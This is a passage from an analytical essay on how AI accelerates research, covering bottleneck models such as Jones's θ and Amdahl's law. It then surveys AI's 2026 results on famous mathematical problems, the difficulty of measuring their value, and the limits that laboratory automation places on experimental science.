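The best-of-N formula also assumes that attempts are independent. Recipes that share most of their ingredients are likely to have similar values, and Jones leaves this case to future work. If 10,000 ideas fall into 100 groups of near-copies, the best of them is little better than the best of 100 independent ideas. An AI system that produces ten times as many ideas by varying the same few may therefore barely improve the best one.

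Similarity between questions can be useful too, because the answer to one helps people guess the answers to others. Carnehl and Schneider model this by placing questions on a line. The answers follow a Brownian path, a continuous random walk, so nearby questions tend to have similar answers. At a distance d beyond the last known answer, the error in the best guess has variance d. Between two known answers a distance X apart, where d is the distance to one of them, the variance is d × (X − d) / X, which is smaller because answers on both sides help.

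People act on a guess only if its variance is below a limit q, and gain 1 − variance / q from doing so. A discovery at a distance d beyond the frontier is then worth

d − d² / (6q)

provided that d is no more than 4q. The first term is the width of the new territory between the old frontier and the discovery. The second is what people lose because they still have to guess the answers in between. With q = 1, a step of 1 is worth 0.83, a step of 2 is worth 1.33, a step of 3 is worth 1.5, and a step of 4 is worth only 1.33 again.

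Researchers who are rewarded for the immediate value of their work choose steps of between 2q and 3q, because distant questions also cost more to answer. The gaps they leave are too small to be worth filling, so the next researcher moves the frontier outwards again. Carnehl and Schneider show that society can gain from "moonshots", which reach much further but have less immediate value. Later researchers can fill the gap, guided by an answer on each side. With q = 1, a question 3 units beyond the frontier has a variance of 3, but one in the middle of a 6-unit gap has a variance of 1.5. Society benefits from funding a moonshot if it is patient and research costs are neither very low nor very high.

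*A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) adds an AI tool that helps people apply what scientists have discovered. The tool perfectly answers any question that lies between two already answered questions, if those two are close enough together, and is no help with other questions. For example, if scientists know a drug's effects at 10 mg and 50 mg, the tool might predict its effect at 30 mg but not at 100 mg.

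Within the tool's range, people no longer lose anything by guessing, so a step of length d is worth the full d. To see how this affects scientists' choices, suppose that research costs nothing and q is 1:

| Range of the AI tool | Scientists' best step | Value of the step |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

A tool with a range of 1 makes no difference, because using it would mean giving up a step worth 1.5 for one worth 1. With a range of 2, scientists take shorter steps so that people can use the tool. With a range of 4, they take longer steps than they would without AI. Moderately capable AI therefore makes scientists less ambitious, and more capable AI makes them more ambitious. The ranges at which this happens depend on research costs.

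Shorter steps aren't necessarily harmful, since the step of 2 is worth more to users than the step of 3 was. But Gans finds that a planner who also cared about future research would keep taking long steps until the tool had a greater range. Scientists therefore shorten their steps too soon, at levels of AI capability where the planner would still take long ones.

This result depends on AI filling gaps in existing knowledge without extending it. Gans expects the same pattern if the tool's accuracy falls gradually with distance instead of all at once. An AI system that finds new proofs is outside the model because it makes its own discoveries. Both models also treat every question as equally important, which leaves out the heavy tails found in patents and profits. If one question far beyond the tool's range were worth a thousand times as much as its neighbours, scientists might well aim for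 it anyway.

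## How speed-ups on some problems and tasks add up

A research tool can fall short because its reach is too narrow, as when an AI system settles minor questions in algebra within an hour but makes no progress on the important ones. It can also run into a bottleneck. For example, a system might plan a cancer trial within an hour but be unable to recruit the patients or shorten the wait for results.

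When a tool speeds up only some problems, its gains on those problems still count in full, but any tasks it doesn't speed up within a problem limit the benefit of speeding up the rest. People often confuse these two limits because both make a tool less useful than its speed suggests.

### How much of the value a method reaches

Give every problem in a field a value v, and let r be 1 if a method speeds the problem up and 0 if it doesn't. The share of value that the method reaches is the sum of r × v divided by the sum of v, or equally the mean of r × v divided by the mean of v. The covariance of r and v is the mean of r × v minus the product of their separate means, so

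share of value reached = share of problems reached + covariance(r, v) / mean(v)

The covariance is zero if the method is equally likely to reach problems of any value, and negative if it is more likely to reach the less valuable ones.

Suppose a field has 100 problems worth 100 units in total, and a method reaches 30 of them, worth 5 units in total. The mean of v is 1, the mean of r is 0.30, and the mean of r × v is 0.05, so the covariance of r and v is 0.05 − 0.30 × 1, or −0.25.

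If the method speeds up work on those problems tenfold, and researchers keep dividing their time as before, the number of results rises 3.7-fold, but their total value rises only 1.45-fold (0.95 + 10 × 0.05). Both figures assume that researchers don't run out of problems of either kind.

Researchers could also change what they work on. In this example, the average problem outside the method's reach is worth about eight times as much as the average problem within it. If all the problems originally took the same amount of work, a tenfold speed-up would make these small problems a slightly better use of time than the others. Moving everyone to them would raise the value produced 1.67-fold. With a fivefold speed-up, the same move would reduce it.

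A method can reach 30% of the problems but only 5% of the value, even if it doesn't favour the least valuable problems. In the survey of American inventions, the most valuable 10% held 81 to 85% of the value. A method that reached none of these and a random third of the rest would reach 30% of all inventions but only 5 to 6% of the value.

Such a gap can be hard to notice. The covariance equals the correlation between r and v multiplied by their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of r is 0.46 for a method that reaches 30% of problems. If the standard deviation of value equalled its mean, a covariance of −0.25 would require a correlation of about −0.55. The values of the French electronics patents had a standard deviation about 9.5 times their mean, so a correlation of −0.06 would be enough. Someone who compared typical problems that AI had solved with typical ones that it hadn't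 might therefore see no difference in value, because nearly all of the difference would come from a few of the most valuable problems.

### Bottlenecks within a single problem

Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, who modelled ideas as recipes) treats research as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, including AI. The rate of progress depends on a generalised mean of the output r at each task:

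progress ∝ (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

The bottleneck parameter, θ, determines what kind of average this is. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, with outputs of 1 and 10. At θ = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, 5.5. At θ = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, 1.8. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the smaller output, 1.

In *AI in Research & Development*, Jones (2026) illustrates the difference with exams and rockets. An exam has a θ of 1, because a strong answer to one question makes up for a weak answer to another. A rocket without an engine won't fly, however good its other parts are. If θ were −1 and researchers became infinitely productive at half of their tasks, progress would only double, because the other half would still be a bottleneck.

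In the model, a research team divides a fixed budget among its tasks to make progress as fast as possible. It gives a task to a machine only if the machine produces at least as much per dollar as a person would. When machines improve, the team can move money from the machines' tasks to the tasks that still limit its progress.

Suppose machines become λ times as productive at the tasks they already do, and those tasks initially take a fraction s of the budget. The rate of progress then rises by a factor of

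(1 − s + s × λ^(−b))^(−1/b), where b = θ / (θ − 1)

This formula comes from the cost of a unit of progress, which is the inverse of progress per dollar. The lowest possible cost is (average of c^b)^(1/b), where c is the cost of a unit of output at each task. Machine tasks contribute a fraction s of that average. Making machines λ times as productive divides c by λ for those tasks, which multiplies their contribution by λ^(−b).

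At θ = −1, b is one half and the formula becomes

(1 − s + s / √λ)^(−2)

Labour takes about two-thirds of R&D spending in official statistics, so Jones sets s, the machine share, at one-third. If machines become ten times as productive, progress is 1.7 times as fast. A hundredfold improvement makes it 2.0 times as fast, and an infinite one 2.25 times, so more than half of the possible gain comes from the first tenfold improvement. Further improvements add less because machine tasks take up less of the budget as they get cheaper, falling to about 5% after a hundredfold improvement.

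Even 2.25 may be too high, because the third of spending that doesn't go on labour includes buildings, materials, microscopes and particle accelerators. If AI does half of the non-labour tasks, infinitely productive AI would make progress only 1.44 times as fast.

### One speed-up combined in three ways

The value of a speed-up depends heavily on how the parts of the work fit together. Suppose AI makes 30% of the work ten times as fast.

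| How the parts combine | Tenfold speed-up on 30% of the work | Unlimited speed-up on 30% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Separate problems whose values add | 3.7-fold | no limit |
| Tasks in Jones's model, θ = −1 | 1.6-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Tasks in fixed proportions (Amdahl's law) | 1.37-fold | 1.43-fold |

If 100 researchers each work on a separate problem of equal value, and 30 of them become ten times as fast, the whole group produces as much as 370 researchers did before.

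Now suppose that one researcher's project takes 100 hours, of which 30 go on writing code. AI cuts those 30 hours to three, so the project takes 73 hours, and the researcher finishes 1.37 times as many projects a year. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s / λ)

The law applies when each project needs a fixed amount of every task. A researcher who can make good use of extra code, perhaps by simulating more experiments before choosing which to run, gains more. At θ = −1, the best plan is to spend about 12 of every 100 hours on code and 88 on everything else. The researcher then produces four times as much code, does 26% more of everything else, and progresses 1.58 times as fast.

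Jones describes Amdahl's law as a harmonic mean, which corresponds to θ = −1. That is correct if the hours spent on each task stay the same. If the researcher can move time between tasks, as in the table, θ = −1 gives 1.58, and the model gives 1.37 only as θ approaches minus infinity.

Both limits can apply to the same tool. A tool might reach the 30% of problems that hold 5% of the value, and speed up 30% of the work on each tenfold. At θ = −1, the field would then produce only about 3% more value than without the tool. If the tool reached a random 30% of problems instead, the gain would be about 17%.

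The 3.7-fold figure is also based on the assumption that each result is useful without the others, which isn't always true. Jones gives the example of health, which depends on many organs, so a patient cured of cancer may soon die of heart disease. If longevity is the goal, separate research problems behave somewhat like tasks within one large problem, and the slowest fields matter most. Bottlenecks also arise after the research is done. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the think tank EIG, discusses one of these, the slow spread of ideas between firms.

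### How strong the bottlenecks are

The results above depend strongly on θ. With one-third of spending on machines, infinitely productive machines would speed up progress by a factor of 3.4 at θ = −0.5, 1.8 at θ = −2, and 1.5 in the limit of fixed proportions. If θ is zero or higher, the speed-up has no upper limit.

The main evidence for a θ near −1 comes from *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2019), which estimated how the citation impact of a team's work depends on the impact of its individual members. Suppose one researcher's work typically gets 10 citations and another's gets 100. If the stronger researcher could make up for the weaker one, their joint papers might get about 55 citations, the ordinary average. At θ = −1, the average is only about 18. Across hundreds of scientific and technological fields, the paper found a negative θ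 in every field and a θ of about −1 in the median field.

But the estimate comes from differences between people, and Jones applies it to machines. A weak co-author may hold back a whole paper through poor judgement, but if software is weak at one task, a person can do that task instead. Co-authors also don't correspond neatly to tasks, since two people often work on the same analysis or argue over the same paragraph.

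The estimate also depends on using citations to measure research output. If twice as many citations reflected four times as much output, for both individuals and teams, the same data would imply a θ of −0.5. θ would still be negative, but the ceiling on progress would rise from 2.25-fold to 3.4-fold.

Jones also offers two informal tests. The first is whether a mistake in one essential step ruins the whole project. If it does, θ is at most zero. An AI system that gets each of 50 such steps right 98% of the time would score 98% on an exam, but it gets all 50 right only 36% of the time. The second test is whether progress speeds up dramatically when machines become vastly better at an important task. A computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for a large regression, which would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economists don't seem to understand the economy enormously better than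 they did before computers.

That comparison offers some evidence about θ but can't establish its value. Jones acknowledges that it is unclear how to measure progress in economics. And before computers, economists had little reason to plan projects around calculations that would take a lifetime, so calculation may have been a small part of their work. If so, speeding it up would have brought only limited gains, even if bottlenecks were weak.

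There is some evidence from machines, but it points both ways. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how far a laboratory shifts from staff to computing power when computing becomes relatively cheaper. It is related to θ by

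σ = 1 / (1 − θ)

so θ = −1 corresponds to σ = 0.5. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu's simplest model gives a σ of 2.58, or a θ of about 0.6, which would mean no ceiling at all.

But the largest AI models also grew, so a realistic experiment needed more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted the experiments a laboratory could run at near full scale, they estimated σ at about zero, meaning that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. They had little data on research computing and assumed that it was always one-third of the computing used for training. This implies that the number of full-scale experiments never changed, which makes the second estimate especially doubtful.

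Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call these findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Models of AI-driven growth usually set σ between 0.5 and 0.67, which corresponds to a θ between −1 and −0.5, but that range draws on estimates of how capital replaces labour in the whole economy. The evidence that θ is negative in most research is fairly good. It is much weaker for any particular value, and weakest for work that AI does. Jones suggests measuring θ directly by varying the inputs to each task in an experiment and recording the effect on the finished research.

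### Whether wide automation removes the bottlenecks

A common reply is that bottlenecks matter only while AI is confined to a few tasks. As it takes over more of the work, fewer tasks remain to hold it back. Jones's model allows for this. If machines become λ times as productive and people keep only a fraction ρ of the tasks they do now, then at θ = −1 the rate of progress rises by a factor of

(s × (1 − ρ(1 − γ)) / (γ√λ) + ρ(1 − s))^(−2)

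where γ is the share of tasks that machines do at the start. Jones sets γ at one half and s at one-third, which implies that machines are already four times as cost-effective as people at the tasks they do. The formula then gives these increases:

| Share of human tasks that machines take over | Machine productivity unchanged | 10 times higher | 100 times higher | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
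| None | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | no limit |

The reply is partly right. When machines are ten times as productive, raising the share of human tasks they take over from 50% to 90% makes progress more than three times as fast. Making them infinitely productive without giving them more tasks only about doubles the speed of progress. Progress cannot become ten times as fast until machines take over roughly half of the human tasks. Once they take over 80%, they need to be only about ten times as productive as now to reach that speed.

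But the first column shows that even if machines took over every human task, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast unless they also became more productive. The few tasks left to people also matter a great deal when machines are very productive. With machines 100 times as productive, automating the last 10% of human tasks would make progress nearly four times as fast.

The large speed-ups in the table also depend on all machines improving, including those that AI can't do much about. Suppose half of non-labour spending goes on things like buildings, materials and telescopes, and these stay as they are. Infinitely productive AI that took over 90% of human tasks would then make progress about 18 times as fast, instead of 225 times. If it took over every human task, progress would be 36 times as fast. Jones expects these initial gains to shrink in fields where further progress gets harder,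 as it has for computer chips.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reaches a similar conclusion about AI research, using a model in which the number of researchers and the amount of computing power are fixed. If AI can perform a fraction a of the tasks, and is so abundant that its own tasks never cause delay, the most research the laboratory can do is

number of researchers × (1 − a)^(−1/b)

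At θ = −1, automating 90% of tasks raises this ceiling to 100 times what the researchers could do alone. Reaching it takes an enormous amount of AI labour, which automating the tasks does not itself provide.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough computing power for AI to do the work of 5,000 more. Automating half the tasks makes research 3.3 times as fast. Automating 83% makes it six times as fast, and automating more than that adds no speed, because the laboratory is already using all its people and computers fully. Only more efficient AI, which gets more work out of the same computers, can speed up research further.

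Tadepalli also estimates whether AI could keep accelerating its own development without extra computers or people. For that to happen, each doubling of total research effort would have to more than double both AI's efficiency and the ceiling set by the remaining human tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that AI succeeds at half the time, and Tadepalli uses these measurements to estimate the ceiling. Each time that length doubles, AI can take over about 60% of the work still left to people.

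At the central estimates, doubling research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient and raises the ceiling about 11-fold. Efficiency is therefore barely improving fast enough, and it was the tighter constraint in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which could be a separate bottleneck, so 49% is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues use a different calculation and conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough, though it seems to be strengthening. They estimate that research productivity has been rising about 9% for each one-point gain on a common index of AI capabilities, and that it would have to rise 15%.

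Cunningham and colleagues also show that efficiency can rise quickly at first even when a bottleneck limits the total gain. Suppose training an AI model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. When that process becomes ten times as efficient, the whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement adds only 9%, far less than a laboratory would expect if it extrapolated from the first. Improving that process alone can never more than double the efficiency of the whole.

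How widely AI can automate research tasks depends on the field. Jones expects AI to have its largest effects where researchers already do all their work on computers, as in algorithm design, and smaller effects where they need a wet laboratory. Pure mathematics is almost entirely reasoning, so AI could in principle do nearly all of its tasks, and the value AI adds there depends mainly on which problems it can solve.

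## Which mathematical problems AI has solved

In January 2026, the open mathematical problems that AI systems could solve by themselves were mostly easy ones that few people had tried. By December, AI had also settled several of the most famous questions in mathematics. General-purpose language models did much of this work, so mathematics is a good test of whether a general method remains limited to the long tail.

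### The Erdős problems in early 2026

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed more than 1,000 problems, which Thomas Bloom lists in a public database. Some are among the hardest in mathematics, and others are side remarks that nobody seriously followed up. On January 4, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proved a version of problem 728. Another AI tool, Aristotle, fixed some minor errors in the proof and translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Problem 728 was the first Erdős problem that the mathematician Terence Tao confirmed AI had solved more or less autonomously.

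Tao also gave several reasons for caution, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. A problem that has been open for 50 years may never have had a serious attempt. Several times, after an AI system "solved" a problem on the list, someone found the solution in an old paper. People can also run autonomous AI on hundreds of problems at little cost, which suits it to the long tail of obscure problems, many of which have straightforward solutions. On harder problems, people still had to plan the overall strategy. Tao estimated that AI could solve only 1–2% of the open Erdős problems with minimal human help.

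Records of actual attempts gave a similar figure. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, in which 1–2% succeeded, mostly on the easier problems. *Scientific Challenge Atlas*, from MICDE, a research institute at the University of Michigan, reports that in a separate effort to produce formal proofs, AI solved 9 of 353 open problems (2.5%) at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

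Without such records, success rates are very hard to judge, because people seldom report failures. Suppose 1,000 people each give an AI system a different problem, it solves 1% of them, and people publish only the successes. Readers see ten solutions, just as they would if only 20 people had tried and the system had solved half the problems. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Tao describes AI's results as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures."

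By spring, some of the solutions were more interesting. Liam Price, who had no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve problem 1196, about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Earlier attempts had begun by restating the problem in terms of probability, and specialists were surprised that ChatGPT solved it in its original form. The mathematician Daniel Litt called the result "reasonably interesting", unlike AI's earlier solutions to Erdős problems (Castelvecchi, 2026, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*). But the models of the time could write proofs of at most three or four pages, far too short for most major problems.

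### From obscure problems to famous ones

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős had proposed in 1946 that, among n points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. This was a central problem in its field, and many mathematicians had worked on it.

The next major result, in September, concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water flow. Mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, with some quantity in the equations growing without limit. OpenAI's model proved that it can if an outside force acts on the fluid. This was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) note in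 *After Math* that the announcement started a debate over how to divide the credit between people and machines. Just before the announcement, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had announced a similar result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They built on a research programme that two other mathematicians had started (Computational Complexity, 2026).

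In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems, and the manuscripts solve or make progress on 372 of them. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs have a Lean version, but the others may still contain errors. DeBardeleben writes that formalizing, reviewing and correcting such results is becoming the slow part of the work.

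About 9% of the problems had a result, compared with 1–2% in January. Part of that rise may be because the 4,000 problems were a different set from the Erdős list, and because the 9% includes partial progress. Still, three hours of computing per result is very little for work that often takes mathematicians months.

The Riemann hypothesis followed in November. It dates from 1859 and concerns the prime numbers, which become rarer, but irregularly, as numbers get larger. A formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number, and the hypothesis implies a very tight limit on its error. On November 20, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) relays Alpöge's account, in which Alpöge steered the work from an easier setting to one that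 seemed to let two ideas be combined, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) points out that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language. Independent mathematicians confirmed it within a day, using several proof-checking programs. There is no readable version. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce one, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

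The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes certain the many results that number theorists had already proved by assuming the hypothesis. But mathematicians also value a proof for the new techniques they can learn from it, and they will find it very hard to learn any from this one.

Few people expected the proof. In August, Anthropic had asked an unreleased Claude model to try to prove the hypothesis. The model failed, but it raised a lower bound in a closely related question from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reported that Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. Both statements may have been correct about the August result, but the proof came less than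 four months later, so a list of problems that AI can't solve goes out of date quickly.

In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that if a four-dimensional shape can be stretched and bent into a sphere with creases allowed, it can also be turned into one without creases. OpenAI published six papers and a Lean proof that one shape is a counterexample. The papers also conclude that there are infinitely many counterexamples, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

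*The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026) calls the conjecture the last great problem of geometric topology. OpenAI's papers disprove it in two ways, one of which uses a theory that Morrison developed with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. Some of the credit for the solution therefore belongs to the people who built the tools that AI used.

The method clearly reached beyond the long tail, but companies also put far more effort into famous problems. OpenAI used up to 10,000 copies of its AI agent on Navier–Stokes, compared with a few hours of computing for a typical October result. Which problems a model can solve therefore depends on how much its owner is willing to spend, as well as on how hard the problems are. Tao (2026) says in *Math 2.0*, an October talk, that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved even after enormous spending on computing.

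### Why a count of solved problems doesn't measure value

Counting problems gives the Riemann hypothesis the same weight as a problem Erdős mentioned in passing. If the distribution of problems' value has a tail index of 1.5, for example, OpenAI's 372 problems could hold from 3% to 45% of the value of all 4,000.

It isn't clear what to count as one result. OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts and 372 groups of results, while a headline in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gave the number of proofs as 377. Another example is the degree–diameter problem, which is to find the largest possible network in which each point has a limited number of connections and can be reached from any other in a limited number of steps. A public table lists the largest known network for 126 combinations of these limits. DeBardeleben counted 192 new records in roughly the first nine months of 2026,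 but they affected only 80 of the 126 entries because people broke some records several times.

Success rates depend heavily on which problems are in the sample:

| Sample | AI's results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open Erdős problems in one formal-proof effort | 9 of 353 solved | 2.5% |
| OpenAI's October release | solutions or progress on 372 of about 4,000 | 9% |
| Millennium Prize Problems still open in 2025 | at least 2 of 6 solved | 33% |
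| Problems given to AlphaEvolve in 2025 | 23 of 67 improved | 34% |
| First Proof, February 2026 | more than 5 of 10 solved | over 50% |

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that writes computer programs and repeatedly improves them. Four mathematicians tried it on a new problem every day or two. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 problems, matched it on 36, and fell short on the other eight. In the First Proof challenge, specialists set ten research questions whose answers they had not published, so the models could not look them up. The figure "more than five" combines the efforts of many entrants, some of whom gave their models considerable help.

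None of these shares measures how much of the value AI reached. Measuring that would require a fixed list of problems, a rating of each problem's importance, and a record of every failure. The ratings should be made before anyone knows which problems AI can solve. Otherwise a company might exaggerate the importance of its results, and sceptics might dismiss any problem AI can solve as unimportant.

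Suppose mathematicians rate 100 problems in advance. They give 80 of them a value of 1, 15 a value of 10, and 5 a value of 100, for a total of 730. An AI system attempts them all and solves 24 of the least valuable, 3 of the middle group and 1 of the most valuable. It has solved 28% of the problems, and these account for 21% of the total value. Without the one top problem, it would have solved 27% of the problems, accounting for only 7% of the value. A fair estimate of the share of value solved therefore needs a sample with many top problems, which are rare by definition.

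The Millennium Prize Problems come close to meeting these requirements in some ways. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose them for their importance in 2000, long before AI could solve any of them, and it is public which ones are still open. AI has solved a larger share of them than of OpenAI's 4,000 problems, which is some evidence against the view that AI mainly solves unimportant problems. But only six were left, companies had strong reasons to concentrate on them, and a famous problem may not have high research value.

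The research group Epoch AI has built a larger sample for this purpose, using mathematicians' opinions to select unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes the collection as a "denominator" for AI's contributions to mathematics. A denominator makes it possible to say how common impressive results are among problems mathematicians care about. But the collection includes only problems whose answers a fairly simple program can check, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* explains. One asks for a polynomial with a particular property, and a proposed polynomial is easy to test. Most theorems don't fit this format, so the sample may not represent mathematics as a whole.

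Even with a good sample, someone has to decide what counts as a solution by AI. Until September 2026, Epoch AI credited a solution to AI only if AI had found it without help, and to people otherwise. It then added a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* records that several problems changed status as a result.

### Why mathematics suited AI

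In *Math 2.0*, Tao attributes AI's success to three features of mathematical proofs. Mathematicians broadly agree on whether a proof is correct, and a computer can check it if it is written in a language like Lean. Finding a proof requires no experiments or real-world data. And AI companies can train their models on a very large digital literature. Companies therefore put mathematics ahead of fields that lack one or more of these features.

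Automatic checking makes repeated attempts much more useful. If a model has a small chance of producing a correct proof on each attempt, enough attempts will almost certainly include one, and Lean can be used to identify it. Without automatic checking, experts would have to read the attempts, which might take them longer than proving the theorem themselves.

In May, checking proofs was still a serious limitation. Castelvecchi reported that researchers could express only a limited range of mathematics in Lean, and that volunteers were extending that range slowly. By November, Claude had written 17 million lines of Lean for a single theorem. AI had thus removed much of a bottleneck on its own progress.

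Yates (2026) notes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that people still have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they meant. For example, suppose a conjecture is about whole numbers greater than 1, but someone accidentally writes a Lean version that includes 0. If the statement is false for 0, an AI system could "disprove" the conjecture in one line, and Lean would accept the proof. Checking the statement is usually far quicker than checking the proof, but it requires someone who understands the problem.

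Some other fields share these advantages. A proof that one algorithm is faster than another is mathematics, and a computer can check exactly whether a new network qualifies for the degree–diameter table. DeBardeleben expects AI to change mathematics, software and algorithm design first.

Work that consists only of reasoning can't always be checked reliably. An economist can derive a model's predictions on a computer and could verify the derivation in Lean, but neither step would show that the model describes a real economy. A philosopher's argument may need no data, but other philosophers can dispute its premises indefinitely. AI can produce more theories in these fields, but identifying the right one is much harder for it than identifying a correct proof. When the answer depends on a measurement that nobody has made, more reasoning can't replace that measurement.

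### Whether good problems will run out

As AI's reach grew, Tao's concern shifted from exaggerated success rates to the supply of problems. In a September Mastodon post, Tao (2026) wrote that AI was using up good open problems like a non-renewable resource. He argued that anyone can invent endless problems, such as finding the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but very few lead to new insights.

A good problem is neither too easy nor impossible with known techniques, so mathematicians look for places where existing methods begin to fail. AI makes these places harder to find. In the same thread, Tao writes that AI has made problems in many areas so much easier that mathematicians can no longer tell which new ones are promising. The line between problems that AI can and can't solve is also unclear, partly because the technology changes so fast and partly because companies don't disclose their failures.

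Tao also fears that mathematicians will stop sharing ideas. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now lead others to attack it with a huge amount of AI before the original project has time to develop. Mathematicians who expect this have a reason to keep promising questions secret. Three days after Tao's posts, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argue that AI companies harm mathematics by treating its open problems as a benchmark.

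Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes that universities reward "motivated explanations" as they have rewarded proofs of open problems. This could also help supply new problems, because people who understand why a theorem is true are better placed to ask what else might be true. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, is more hopeful than the declaration and finds mathematicians' responses to AI generally positive, even though they expect their daily work to change.

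*The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026) quotes a report in which Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences expects human expertise to remain essential for identifying promising questions. But AI sometimes turns up new questions too. Five mathematicians who study permutations, the ways of reordering a set of items, used AlphaEvolve to write a program that searched for the largest possible value of a certain quantity. When they studied the program, they found that some of these permutations form high-dimensional cubes. Nobody had asked about cubes, and according to Quanta Magazine, the structure had gone unnoticed for 50 years. Mathematicians still had to recognise that the pattern was interesting.

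How much a shortage would matter depends on how quickly people and AI can add good problems. Suppose mathematicians have 1,000 good open problems, add 50 a year and solve 40. If AI raises the number solved to 400 a year and the number added to 100, the stock runs out in a little over three years. After that, mathematicians can solve only the 100 new problems added each year, which is still 2.5 times as many as they solved before AI. If secrecy and discouragement instead cut the number of new problems to 20 a year, the stock runs out sooner, and mathematicians then solve half as many good problems a year as they did before AI.

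## Which problems AI reaches where answers must be tested by experiment

A computer can check a proof, but a chemist who wants to know whether a molecule kills a bacterium has to make the molecule and test it. The cost of such experiments limits how many ideas an AI system can try. AI research falls in between, because its experiments run entirely on computers but can be slow, expensive and noisy.

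### Why laboratories automate some tasks first

Robots already do a lot of laboratory work, such as cloning genes and producing proteins in bacteria. Machines are good at doing the millionth test the same way as the first, which is much of the difficulty when laboratories repeat these tasks on a huge scale.

Many other tasks are small and peculiar. One doctoral student wanted to watch plant cells rebuild their walls, and the cells did better in coconut water. Processed coconut water doesn't work, and nobody knows exactly which compounds are responsible, so the student bought a fresh coconut, cracked it open in the laboratory and filtered the water. Research on plants, animals and fungi involves many such procedures. They take care and expertise, but any one laboratory may perform each of them only a few times.

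Suppose automating a procedure with a robot costs $200,000, and each automated run saves $20 of labour. The savings cover the cost after 10,000 runs. A company that does 100,000 runs a year would reach that point in about five weeks, while a laboratory that does 30 a year would need more than 300 years. AI could reduce the set-up cost by designing and debugging the robot's instructions, but even if the cost fell to $20,000, the laboratory would still need about 33 years to recover it.

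Automation is therefore likely to spread one procedure at a time, starting with the most frequently repeated. Most of the many laboratory tasks that are each done only rarely would require robots with general manual skills, which could also repair a car or fix a leaking pipe. This is a prediction only about the order in which tasks will be automated, not about how soon such robots will arrive. Mathematics doesn't have this limit, since a language model can switch from number theory to topology without new equipment.

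How often laboratories repeat a task is a poor guide to the value of its results. The work behind CRISPR and messenger-RNA vaccines began with a few dedicated researchers, not with a large automated screen. Automation could even draw money away from such work, because funders and investors find it easier to justify projects that will produce large datasets, and cheaper large-scale experiments make those projects even more attractive.

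### AlphaFold and the distance from a protein to a drug

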